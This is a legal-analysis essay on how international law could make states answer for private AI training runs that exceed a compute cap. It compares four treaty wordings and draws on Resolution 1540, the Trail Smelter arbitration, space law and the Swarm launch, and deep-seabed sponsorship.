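Waiting for the event before finding a breach makes little sense if the event is a catastrophe. Suppose a treaty's only duty were to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. State A could let its firms train any model without safeguards and would not be in breach until a catastrophe happened. By then a judgment might do little for State B, and in the worst case nobody would be left to bring a claim.

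Even after a much smaller disaster, there may be nothing left for the law to stop. The Commission gives the example of a duty to prevent the publication of certain information, which may become pointless once somebody has published it. The same would be true of a duty to prevent firms from releasing the weights of a dangerous model, because anyone can copy them once they are released.

Still, there are reasons for the rule. Governments often fail to take useful precautions, and usually nothing happens. If every such failure were a breach, courts would have to judge whether precautions were adequate for events that never occurred. Even before a breach, the duty exists, so State B can demand that State A act and, if a court has jurisdiction, ask for interim orders, which create separate binding obligations. Bosnia obtained such orders in 1993, but they did not prevent the massacre two years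 later.

The objection holds for a treaty that names only the catastrophe, but drafters can avoid it by choosing an earlier event. A cap on training runs already does this, because the breach occurs before anyone uses the model. Drafters can go further by forbidding attempts. The Genocide Convention makes attempts punishable, so an attempt that a state should have prevented is enough to put that state in breach. State B may also have a remedy if State A announces that it will no longer restrain its firms. Under the law of treaties, repudiating a treaty is a material breach, and the Commission notes that this can happen before performance is due.

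### The over-limit run under each wording

The following table applies the four wordings to four versions of the over-limit run:

- *Attempted*: on day 2, Firm F is still below the cap but plans to exceed it. State A has missed the deadline for banning such runs and checks nothing.
- *Stopped*: State A has a law and a competent regulator, which halts the run on day 2, at about 7 × 10^23 operations.
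- *Completed unnoticed*: State A has passed the law but hired no inspectors, and the run finishes.
- *Completed despite good regulation*: Firm F hides the run from a careful regulator by splitting it between two data centres.

| The run is | Duty to try | Duty to ensure | Duty to enact and enforce | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | No breach yet | No breach yet | Breach since the deadline for the law | No breach yet |
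| Stopped | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Completed unnoticed | Breach from day 3 | Breach from day 3 | Breach, probably since State A left the law without inspectors | Breach from day 3 |
| Completed despite good regulation | No breach | Probably no breach, unless "ensure" means "guarantee" | No breach | Breach from day 3 |

Luck can change some of these results. If Firm F runs out of money on day 2 of the attempted run, State A never breaches the duty to try, the duty to ensure or the guarantee, even though it did nothing to stop the firm. If the run halted on day 40 instead, State A would have broken the guarantee, and under the duty to try the tribunal would ask whether a reasonable regulator could have acted before the run passed the cap.

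The duty to enact and enforce is the only one that a careless State A would breach before Firm F exceeds the cap. It is also the easiest to check from abroad, because State B can read State A's statutes without spies or access to Firm F's data centre. State B would need more information to judge whether State A enforces them.

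## Resolution 1540 and the duty to control non-state actors

A treaty duty to ban large training runs binds only the states that join the treaty. In April 2004, however, the UN Security Council used Resolution 1540 to require every UN member to pass laws that keep private people and organisations from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a British speech to the Council in March 2026, MacNaughtan called it the only universal and legally binding instrument that does this.

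### Why the Council acted, and why states had to obey

The Council worried that terrorists willing to kill thousands, as on 11 September 2001, might obtain such weapons. It was also worried about private trade. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts how the world learned in February 2004 of a nuclear black market run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. Some of the network's centrifuge parts had come from an engineering company in Malaysia, which said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

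Existing treaties were badly suited to such a network. Asada (2007), in *WMD Terrorism and Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that the weapons treaties aimed mainly to stop proliferation to states, and that the anti-terrorism treaties were a patchwork. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, forbids its nuclear-weapon parties to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and forbids the other parties to receive them. It does not require governments to punish a dealer in centrifuge parts, and India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined it.

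According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the United States and the United Kingdom discussed early versions of the resolution between themselves, then reached agreement with China, France and Russia, the other permanent members of the Council. The ten elected members received a draft only after that. More than thirty other states commented on it at an open meeting on 22 April, which is unusual for a draft resolution. The Council made a few changes and adopted it unanimously six days later. The process took several months, whereas governments had negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade.

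No parliament had to ratify the resolution, because states had already agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when they joined the UN Charter, which is itself a treaty. Chapter VII of the Charter lets the Council determine that something threatens international peace and decide what states must do about it. In Resolution 1540 the Council declared that the spread of these weapons was such a threat and invoked Chapter VII. Under Article 103 of the Charter, these obligations override a state's other treaty obligations. But the Council chose not to override the main weapons treaties, and paragraph 5 of the resolution preserves the rights and duties of their parties.

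States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but when it "calls upon" them to act, it is only urging them. The resolution calls upon states to submit a first report within six months, so a state that never reports has probably not broken international law by that alone.

### What paragraphs 1 to 3 require

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* puts its binding duties in the first three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The duty took effect at once, and the paragraph does not mention what the state knew. If the Council copied this wording into a resolution on AI training runs, State A might breach it by subsidising Firm F's electricity while the firm attempted a forbidden run, even if no official knew how large the run was. State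 A would answer that electricity sold to every factory on the same terms is not support.

Under paragraph 2, states must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from activities including making, possessing, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and anyone who assists or finances the activity. A bank that knowingly funds a private weapons laboratory should therefore be breaking the law in every country. Like the two weapons conventions, the paragraph sets no date and lets states follow their national procedures, but after twenty years, slow procedures hardly excuse a state that still lacks these laws.

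Resolution 1540 requires laws that are both "appropriate" and "effective". "Appropriate" lets a state fit its law to its circumstances, so a country with no chemical industry does not need an inspectorate like Germany's. "Effective" limits that freedom, because a ban that nobody enforces is ineffective in any country. The resolution does not say who decides whether a law meets both requirements.

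Paragraph 3 requires states to account for weapons-related items and keep them secure in production, use, storage and transport. States must also protect these items physically, police their borders against smugglers and brokers, and control exports. The export rules must cover goods passing through a country, the financing and transport of shipments, and the final user, and must set criminal or civil penalties for violations.

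These controls extend to "related materials", which include equipment and technology with civilian uses. An item qualifies if it could be used for the weapons and is either covered by relevant treaties or arrangements or included on a national control list. The resolution only calls upon states to draw up such lists, and only "when necessary", so a state can limit some of its own duties by listing few items. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, Pakistan argued in 2004 that nobody could impose on outsiders the lists of closed clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports.

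### Whether a licensed AI firm would be a non-state actor

A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read this definition as wide enough to cover ordinary businesses as well as terrorists. Their example is a company that transports chemical weapons without the government authorisation it needs. If the same company had the authorisation, it would fall outside the definition. The test is therefore whether a state has authorised the particular activity, regardless of who owns the company.

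The nuclear powers needed a definition like this. Private contractors help maintain the American nuclear arsenal, and the United States would not have voted for a resolution that obliged it to outlaw their work.

Suppose the Council obliged all states to prohibit non-state actors from conducting training runs above 10^24 operations, and kept the same footnote. If State A has no law on training runs, Firm F's run of 3 × 10^25 operations is legal there, but State A has not authorised it. Firm F should count as a non-state actor, because otherwise a state could escape its duty to prohibit such runs by passing no law. If Firm F has a permit for 9 × 10^23 operations and exceeds it, the firm is again acting without authority, at least from the point where it passes the permitted number.

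But if State A grants a permit for the full 3 × 10^25, Firm F is acting under State A's authority and is not a non-state actor, so the resolution does not require State A to prohibit the run. The permit also does not make the run State A's own act under the rules on attribution. This would be a serious gap, since the companies most able to exceed a cap are large, well-known firms that governments are likely to license.

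State B could try to close the gap by arguing that Firm F's authority is not "lawful". If a treaty already forbids State A to permit runs above the cap, its permit is unlawful under international law and arguably gives Firm F no lawful authority. This argument works only against a state that has accepted the cap elsewhere, because nothing outside the resolution makes the permit unlawful for a state that has refused to join the treaty.

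A version of paragraph 3 would help State B a little more. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that the duty to establish domestic controls is not limited to non-state actors, so it also covers licensed industry and governments' own stocks. State A would have to keep records of Firm F's chips and make the firm guard its model weights, whether or not the firm had a permit. But State A could still let the firm train a model of any size. To prevent that, the drafters would have to define a non-state actor as anyone other than an organ of the state, or forbid permits above the cap.

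### The Committee and its matrices

The Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to monitor how states carry out the resolution. It originally gave the Committee no more than two years, but then extended the mandate several times. Most recently, in November 2022, it voted to extend the mandate by ten years, until 30 November 2032, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). Although the vote was unanimous, *Non-Proliferation* (2022), from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, calls the negotiations difficult.

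The Committee's main instrument is the matrix, a large form that its experts fill in for each state. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, most of the information comes from the state's own reports, and the rest from other official government sources. An "X" means the Committee considers that the state has taken relevant steps or cited a law or practice as evidence of them. A question mark means the evidence is incomplete or may not be relevant, and a blank means there is too little information. The Committee shows each state its updated matrix before publishing it, and publishes it only if the state consents.

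The Committee says that the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance", and that an X does not prove that a state has fully met the obligation. They serve mainly to arrange technical help. The form is still very detailed. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, cites a 2016 Committee report that counted 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each of the 193 member states.

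An AI committee built on this pattern would be of little help to State B. If State A had passed a law against runs above the cap but hired no inspectors, the experts could still enter an X for the law. State B might have satellite pictures and leaked documents about Firm F, but a matrix drawn from official sources has no obvious place for them.

The Committee also cannot punish anyone. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, calls the resolution's approach collaborative because it does not require sanctions or any other enforcement mechanism. Any one of the Committee's fifteen members can block even routine work, because proposals from its experts go through a no-objection procedure, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). At a briefing in November 2025, the United States complained that the experts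 could not attend regional meetings because one Council member opposed it, and Russia objected to what it saw as attempts to take the experts beyond their mandate.

The Committee has also been understaffed. In March 2026 only six of its nine expert posts were filled, and it had no chair because the Council was still negotiating who would lead its committees. It had been in the same position a year earlier, when the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 10 March 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025) reported that the Committee was still considering its programme of work for the year.

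### What states have done

The chair of the 1540 Committee (2025) told an open briefing in October 2025 that 185 member states had submitted a first report and eight had not. The figures were the same in the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023). Participation has grown in other ways. The number of states with a designated contact point rose from 142 in March 2023 to 157 in March 2026, and 39 states had submitted voluntary action plans by October 2025.

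None of these numbers measures how well a country guards its laboratories or checks its exports. The Committee's latest comprehensive review, completed in 2022, covered states' actual measures. In 2023 the chair said that progress had been steady but that full implementation "remains a long-term task", with complications that vary by obligation, type of weapon and region.

Export controls show how large the remaining gaps can be. Six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have passed national export control laws, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. The other five may control some goods through customs law, but paragraph 3 has required all eleven to have appropriate effective export controls since 2004. Several of the world's busiest shipping routes pass through the region.

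Limited capacity is part of the explanation. When the Council discussed the resolution in March 2026, several members spoke of uneven capacities and limited access to technical help, especially in developing countries. The chair's October 2025 briefing listed 46 states and 20 organisations willing to help, but only five requests had arrived in about a year. A ministry with two officials working on arms control may find even the request hard to prepare, and may have more urgent problems than a nuclear black market.

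The Committee will know more about how states are implementing the resolution after its next comprehensive review, due before December 2027. It began updating the matrices for that review in 2026.

### The objections, and how far the replies go

Several governments objected in 2004 that the Council was acting as a legislature. The Council normally responds to a particular crisis, such as an invasion. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, it had imposed general rules of this kind only once before, in Resolution 1373, which ordered states to suppress terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Lawyers had long accepted that no international legislature existed, Talmon (2005) recalls in *The Security Council as World Legislature*. India complained that fifteen states were both writing the non-proliferation rules and supervising them, and its representative asked, "But who will monitor the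 monitors?" Wang lists Algeria, Egypt, Iran, Mexico, Nepal, Pakistan, South Korea and Switzerland among the other states that objected.

Some lawyers also argue from the text of Article 26 of the Charter that the Council may propose new weapons rules but may not impose them under Chapter VII. The article gives the Council the role of drawing up plans for regulating armaments and submitting them to the members.

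The United Kingdom replied that the resolution was a cooperative effort to strengthen treaties and bring more states into them, not legislation. This is hard to accept, because the resolution orders every state to pass laws whether or not it has joined any treaty. The argument from urgency is better. Negotiating a treaty can take years, states can refuse to join it, and smugglers would use the territory of those that refused. Asada defends the Council's method on such grounds, but considers it legitimate only under certain conditions. Wang denies that the Council has acquired a general power to legislate, but still considers the resolutions binding. The dispute has not stopped governments from treating Resolution 1540 as law. In March 2026, all Council members called it a central pillar of non-proliferation.

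Pakistan instead feared that a Chapter VII resolution might serve as an excuse for an invasion. The United Kingdom answered that any enforcement action "would require a new Council decision", and Germany and the United States gave similar assurances. This made it easier for worried states to accept the resolution, but any government inclined to ignore it also learned that enforcement would not follow automatically.

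The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that one detailed code could not fit 193 countries. But governments could have had more guidance much sooner. The Committee approved its first technical guide to export controls in 2025, twenty-one years after the duty began, and the guide is voluntary.

Defenders of the resolution can point to real changes in response to the charge that states comply only on paper. Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* credits the resolution with steady advances in implementation and with the reporting system itself. Many ministries where nobody had thought about private weapons dealers now have someone whose job includes the subject. But the Committee relies so heavily on governments' self-reports that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a country has a working system or only a well-drafted statute.

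### Why no state has had to answer for a breach

No well-known judgment or Security Council decision holds a state responsible for breaching Resolution 1540. A court or the Council could in principle do so, because a state that ignores a binding Council decision commits an internationally wrongful act.

It is hard to get a ruling that a state has breached the resolution. The 1540 Committee does not rule on compliance. The Security Council could, but a decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The resolution does not give any court the power to hear disputes about it, so a state bringing a claim would need the other state's consent or a treaty that gave a court jurisdiction. It would then have to prove that the other state's laws were not "appropriate" or not "effective", terms that no court has yet had to define. The easiest claim would be against a state with no relevant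 law at all, but other governments have usually preferred to offer such states training, and many of those governments probably have gaps in their own laws.

If the Council adopted a similar resolution on AI, State B might therefore have a sound legal claim over Firm F's run but no forum in which to bring it. Its position would be worst if State A were a permanent member. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so State A could veto any measure against itself.

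### What an AI version would need

The Security Council would first have to determine that some kind of AI development threatens international peace. When it adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, it could rely on decades of treaties that had already condemned the weapons involved. Unlike a private nuclear bomb, a large training run may have a legitimate use, such as producing a model that helps doctors and programmers.

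An AI resolution would also need to define what states must control. Resolution 1540 was able to borrow from existing treaties and control lists. An AI resolution would have to state how to count the operations in a training run, and somebody would have to revise the limit as training methods became more efficient. The Security Council's diplomats are not well placed to do this, so the Council would probably have to rely on a technical body.

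The duties in Resolution 1540 would carry over fairly well to an AI treaty. States would withhold support from unauthorised runs, prohibit them by law, account for large stocks of chips, make companies guard model weights, and control exports of both chips and weights. Companies would do much of the work, as they do now under Resolution 1540. UNODA's newsletter describes how the delivery company DHL screens its shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN sanctions lists. Cloud providers could similarly check who is renting thousands of chips. The committee in charge would need powers that the 1540 Committee lacks, above all to use evidence from non-governmental sources and to state publicly that a country is in breach.

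China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States could each veto such a resolution. Datan (2005) describes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* how the 2004 text narrowed during drafting into a code of conduct that these five could agree on. The resolution required relatively little of them because it left their own arsenals alone. Norway said at the time that non-proliferation and disarmament were "two sides of the same coin", but the resolution contains no duty to disarm. A cap on all private training runs would be a much greater burden for the United States and China, which host most of the leading AI companies.

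The Council has also become less willing to make general rules. Wang finds that the Council has largely avoided legislative resolutions for the past decade, partly because of what members learned from Resolution 1540 and partly because great-power relations have changed. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, even though the Outer Space Treaty already bans them there. A rival Russian draft failed the next month for lack of votes.

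The permanent members might accept a narrower resolution aimed at terrorists and criminals who steal model weights or train dangerous models in secret. It would probably keep Resolution 1540's exception for anyone acting under a state's lawful authority, and so exempt every firm licensed by its own government. States without AI companies could complain, as the non-nuclear states did, that the rules restrained everyone except those most able to do harm.

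A resolution that covered licensed firms would be realistic only if the United States and China had already agreed to a cap between themselves. Both would then have a reason to stop their companies from moving to countries outside the agreement. If Firm F rented a data centre in State C, which had refused to join the treaty, a Chapter VII resolution could still oblige State C to prohibit the run.

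## Treaties that make states answer for private activity

Resolution 1540 orders states to control private weapons dealers, but it does not make a state pay for the damage those dealers cause. Governments have sometimes accepted heavier obligations, as Canada did in a dispute over a smelter and many states did in treaties on outer space and the deep seabed. Under Article 55 of the Articles, special rules like these apply instead of the general rules of responsibility.

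### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s and 1930s a private firm, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company, smelted lead and zinc at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the plant drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and forests.

Under the general rules, the United States would have struggled to attribute fumes from a private company's smelter to Canada. The two governments avoided the question through a convention signed at Ottawa in April 1935. Canada agreed to "cause to be paid" $350,000 for all damage before 1932, and both sides agreed to let a tribunal decide what Canada owed for later damage. The arbitrators wrote in 1938, in the first of their two awards in the *Trail smelter case* (1941), that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility". The United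 States therefore did not have to show that Canada controlled the smelter or had supervised it badly. The words "cause to be paid" also left Canada free to collect the money from the company.

The figure of $350,000 came from the 1931 report of a joint commission of the two countries, which had investigated the fumes. According to the United Nations summary of the report, the commission allowed compensation for damage to a county's property but not for the taxes the county said it had lost. It also refused claims from shopkeepers for lost trade and from professionals for lost income. The money was to go into a trust fund for the people harmed.

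The arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman, toured the valley in July 1937 and inspected the plant. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, records that they awarded another $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937. They thought the data too poor to settle how the smelter should operate in future, so the governments gave them until the end of 1940 to decide.

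The final award, reprinted in *Judicial Decisions Involving Questions of International Law* (1941), required the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington State, and it set up a system for controlling the smelter's emissions. If the fumes still caused damage, the United States would receive an indemnity, even if the smelter had kept to every limit. The two governments would agree on how to set the amount.

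Lawyers remember the case mainly for the principle that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. That principle helped create the modern duty of prevention. The payments had a narrower basis, Canada's consent. State A and State B could settle a dispute over the over-limit run in the same way, with State A accepting responsibility without conceding that Firm F had acted for it. But State B could not use that settlement against another government that had not agreed to it.

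### Private companies in space

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve outer space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private companies to operate there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows companies but makes governments answer for them. Under Article VI, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. States must also assure that these activities conform to the treaty. Article VI also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for non-governmental activities.

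The article matters far more now than it did in 1967. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), by the space lawyer Jack Wright Nelson, reports that a rocket took off about every 28 hours in 2025 and that commercial providers carried out 70% of launches. Lawyers still disagree about what the article makes states answerable for.

On the traditional reading, "national activities" are the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. A private company's conduct in space then counts as the state's own, even if the government neither ordered nor controlled it. This is a large exception to the general rules on attribution. The space lawyer Bin Cheng, who gave this reading its best-known defence, pointed out that Article VI makes states responsible both for national activities and for assuring that these conform to the treaty. Many treaties oblige states to ensure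 that private parties comply, but Article VI also makes states responsible for the activities themselves, and that clause should add something. If "national activities" covered only conduct that already counted as the state's, the reference to non-governmental entities would be almost pointless.

The drafting history also supports this reading. The text came almost word for word from a Soviet draft, and two Soviet lawyers later explained that if a state let private companies operate in space, responsibility would still rest entirely with the state.

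Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, argued in 2010 that "national activities" means only activities of the nation. The treaty's ban on "national appropriation" of the Moon is usually understood as a ban on claims by states, so "national" should mean something similar in Article VI. Steven Bartz adds that "national" does not appear in the sentence on private activities, which requires only authorisation and supervision. On this view, the general rules still determine whether a company's conduct counts as the state's own. If it does not, the state answers only for how well it supervises the company.

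The traditional reading is stronger because it leaves no part of the article redundant and fits how most states have acted. The narrow reading also leaves a gap, because if purely private missions are not "national activities", states have no express duty to make them conform to the treaty.

Nelson thinks the two readings will usually lead to the same result. A state cannot lawfully authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, such as testing weapons on the Moon. If the state fails to notice such a test, it has probably supervised badly. This argument is convincing for missions that a government approves or neglects, but the readings lead to different results when a company deceives a careful regulator. If a treaty on training runs used the traditional version of Article VI, State A would be in breach as soon as Firm F exceeded the cap, however well the firm had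 hidden its run. Under the narrow version, State A's inspections could be a complete defence.

The traditional reading can also let private companies shape customary law, which governments may dislike. M.J. Durkee, whom Nelson quotes, argues that a private mission attributed to a state can count as that state's practice, and so help to form customary law. If a company publicly asserts a legal right in space and acts on it while its government stays silent, the government may seem to have accepted the company's view.

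### Paying for damage from space objects

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, rather than Article VI, covers liability for damage, such as when a satellite falls on a house. The 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage* (the Liability Convention) supplies the details. It makes the "launching State" liable, which means any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility from which it takes off. One launch can therefore have several launching states, and a victim's government may claim the full amount from any of them.

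Whether fault matters depends on where the damage happens. The launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, so it must pay even if everyone took proper care. If one satellite damages another in orbit, the state pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. People on the ground have not accepted the risk and can do nothing to avoid falling debris, whereas satellite operators chose to take part in a dangerous activity.

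The Liability Convention covers death, injury and damage to property, and governments present the claims. The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that broke up over northern Canada in 1978. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million.

A state can pass much of this cost on to its companies by requiring them, as a condition of their licence, to buy insurance or promise to reimburse it. Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar note in *Responsibility in Space Law* that states often attach technical, financial or administrative conditions to authorisations, partly to help them supervise. But the foreign victim's government does not have to wait for the company to pay.

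State B would need a rule like Article VI to complain about the over-limit run itself. It could use rules based on the Liability Convention only if the model later caused harm, because exceeding a cap does not injure anyone or damage property.

### The Swarm satellites

In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a California start-up, got around the American licensing system for satellites. It wanted to test four communication satellites called SpaceBEEs, each a quarter the size of a standard small satellite. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, had refused permission because radar might not track such small objects reliably, which raised the risk of collisions.

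Swarm launched them anyway a month later. According to Quartz's *An unauthorized satellite launch in India threatens US regulatory reform in space*, the launch broker Spaceflight Industries connected Swarm with Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, which sold it room on an Indian rocket. The FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018) records that Swarm admitted the launch only after the FCC had discovered it.

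In the settlement, announced in December 2018, Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018) said the fine would warn other small-satellite companies to follow the rules. FCC commissioner Michael O’Rielly, in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O’Rielly* (2018), said the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone and thought the bad publicity was more likely to do so. The FCC's staff had negotiated an even lower sum, which other commissioners rejected.

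Ten months after the fine, the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019) granted Swarm a licence, with conditions, for a constellation of satellites. Firm F might consider a similar fine worth paying to be first.

Just Security's *Rogue Satellites Launched Into Outer Space* notes that after the launch, the FCC reminded the industry that licensing helps the United States meet its treaty obligations, particularly those under the Outer Space Treaty. In April 2024, the FCC presented the case to the United Nations' legal subcommittee on outer space as an example of American enforcement.

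Whether the United States broke the treaty depends on how one reads Article VI. On the traditional reading, the launch was an American national activity that lacked the authorisation the treaty requires, so another party could argue that the United States was in breach. On the narrow reading, the United States had a good defence because it required a licence, refused to grant one, investigated the launch and imposed a penalty. The weak point in that defence is that the United States did not find out about the launch until the satellites were in orbit. The FCC knew that Swarm wanted to launch and could have asked launch providers not to carry the satellites.

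India may have had duties too. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, suggests that both the state where a private company operates and the state of the company's nationality could count as national states under Article VI. If a SpaceBEE had injured somebody on the ground, India would have been absolutely liable, because the rocket took off from its territory. The United States, which had refused permission, might have paid nothing, since it is debatable whether a state "procures" a launch that one of its companies buys against its wishes.

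That result protects victims, since a launch site is much easier to identify than the owner of a small piece of metal, though it looks unfair to India. It also gives launching countries a reason to check their customers' licences. *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* reports that the broker, Spaceflight Industries, decided on its own to start checking its customers' licences. The nearest equivalent for a training run is a cloud company in State C that rents chips to Firm F without asking whether State A has approved the run.

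### Sponsoring a deep-sea miner

The seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which lawyers call the Area, belongs to no state. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, its minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages them. A private company that wants to explore or mine there needs a contract with the Authority and a state to sponsor it. The sponsor must be the company's state of nationality, and if another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too.

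A state that does not want to answer for a mining company can refuse to sponsor it, even if the company is its own. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about ten thousand people, planned to sponsor a private miner but worried about liability because it could not have paid for a serious accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority's council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), what a sponsor owes. The chamber answered unanimously in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

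The convention gives sponsoring states the "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors obey the rules. The Chamber read this as a duty of due diligence. It explained that treaties use "ensure" as a compromise where it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every private violation, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributable to the state. The Chamber found support in the French and Spanish texts, whose verbs (*veiller à* and *velar*) suggest overseeing compliance more than achieving it.

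A sponsor must pass laws and take administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for making the contractor comply. A private contract with the company is not enough. The contract may be secret, so outsiders could not check what the state had required, and only the company could enforce it against the state. By the same reasoning, State A could not meet a supervision duty merely by having Firm F sign a promise to stay below the cap.

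Sponsors also have what the Chamber called direct obligations, which they must meet whatever the contractor does. The most important are to

- assist the Authority in controlling activities in the Area,
- apply a precautionary approach,
- apply the best environmental practices,
- ensure that guarantees are available if the Authority issues an emergency order to protect the marine environment,
- provide a way for victims of pollution to claim compensation, and
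- conduct environmental impact assessments.

The Chamber held that the precautionary approach is also part of the general duty of diligence, and that it applies where the scientific evidence is insufficient but there are plausible indications of risk. A sponsor that disregards those indications breaches its duty. This approach is especially relevant to AI because, under a similar rule, State A could not defend its lack of supervision by saying that experts still disagree about whether large models are dangerous.

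Poor states wanted to know whether they could meet a lower standard. The Chamber said they could not, except under rules such as the precautionary approach, which states apply according to their capabilities. If the standard were lower for poor countries, companies from rich ones could set up subsidiaries there to escape strict regulation. The Chamber called such countries sponsors "of convenience", an allusion to the flags of convenience under which many merchant ships sail.

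### When the miner cannot pay

The contractor bears the main liability for damage that its wrongful acts cause, and must pay the full amount. The sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage. The claimant must prove the causal link, which is often difficult. After a spill, for example, it would have to show both that the sponsor's inspections were poor and that better ones would have prevented the spill. The Chamber rejected the argument that sponsors are strictly liable and confirmed that the contractor's conduct is not attributed to them.

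Suppose a mining accident causes $500 million of damage and the contractor has only $50 million. If the accident happened because the sponsoring state had no mining law, the state owes the remaining $450 million. It owes nothing if it had good laws and enforced them, or if it was careless but nobody can prove that its carelessness caused the accident. In both cases, the victims bear the $450 million loss.

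Some states had argued that the sponsor should cover whatever the contractor could not pay. The Chamber found that the convention did not provide for this. It added that customary law did not require it either, because governments had not accepted a general rule making states liable for damage from lawful acts. It suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund instead.

Under the convention's own rules, a sponsoring state is liable only if damage occurs. If it neglects its duties and no damage results, it may still be responsible under customary law. It would have to correct its laws, but would have no cleanup to pay for.

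The gap is defensible because it makes states more willing to join. If sponsors had to pay for every accident, small countries like Nauru could not afford to sponsor anyone. A careful sponsor would also have to pay as much as a careless one, so it would have less reason to be careful. But the rule leaves the loss with people who had no say in the project, and the gap is widest for the largest accidents because they are the most likely to bankrupt a company.

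### What states accepted, and what they got for it

| | Who pays | Whether fault matters | What the state gets in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail Smelter | Canada, which could collect the money from the company | No, once the fumes had caused damage | An end to the dispute, and a smelter that could keep running |
| Outer space | The launching state, which can recover the money from the company | Not for damage on the ground, but yes in orbit | Access to space for its companies |
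| Deep seabed | The contractor, and the sponsor only if its own failure caused the damage | Yes, for the sponsor | Access to minerals that no state owns, and a defence if it has supervised well |

States accepted responsibility without fault where they could predict what it would cost. Canada accepted it for the fumes of a single smelter, in a valley where automatic instruments could measure the sulphur dioxide. When governments negotiated the Liability Convention, very few countries could launch objects into space, and launches were hard to hide, so each government could roughly count the objects it might have to pay for.

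Frontier AI looks similar if we count only the largest training runs. A handful of companies carry them out, in large buildings that use unusual amounts of power. State A could probably list every company able to repeat Firm F's run of 3 × 10^25 operations, but it would have more trouble listing those able to exceed the cap of 10^24, which takes far fewer chips. A government that accepts responsibility under a lower cap therefore knows less about which companies it may have to answer for.

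Harm from a finished model is also much harder to trace than harm from a crashed satellite. Thousands of customers may use the model, somebody may copy or modify it, and a criminal may combine it with other tools. If an attack shuts down hospitals in State B, investigators may never establish which model the attackers used or where a company trained it. State A would be accepting liability for an unknown number of events of unknown size. So it is easier to imagine governments accepting liability without fault for a training run that exceeds a cap, which is a single event in a known place, than for all the damage that models might do.

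The space and seabed regimes also require permission before the activity starts. A miner cannot get a contract from the Authority without a sponsoring state, which can examine the company, impose conditions or refuse. A satellite company needs both a licence and a rocket, so each launch is another chance for somebody to check the licence. Swarm was able to launch without one because the launch sellers did not insist on seeing it.

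Governments could license large training runs as they license rocket launches, because companies spend months buying chips and arranging power. But a company that already owns ten thousand chips for serving customers can switch them to training without building or buying anything, while a rocket company needs a new rocket, or at least a launch pad, for each launch. Licensing only the data centre would therefore be a weaker safeguard than licensing launches, unless the regulator could also see how the company used the chips.

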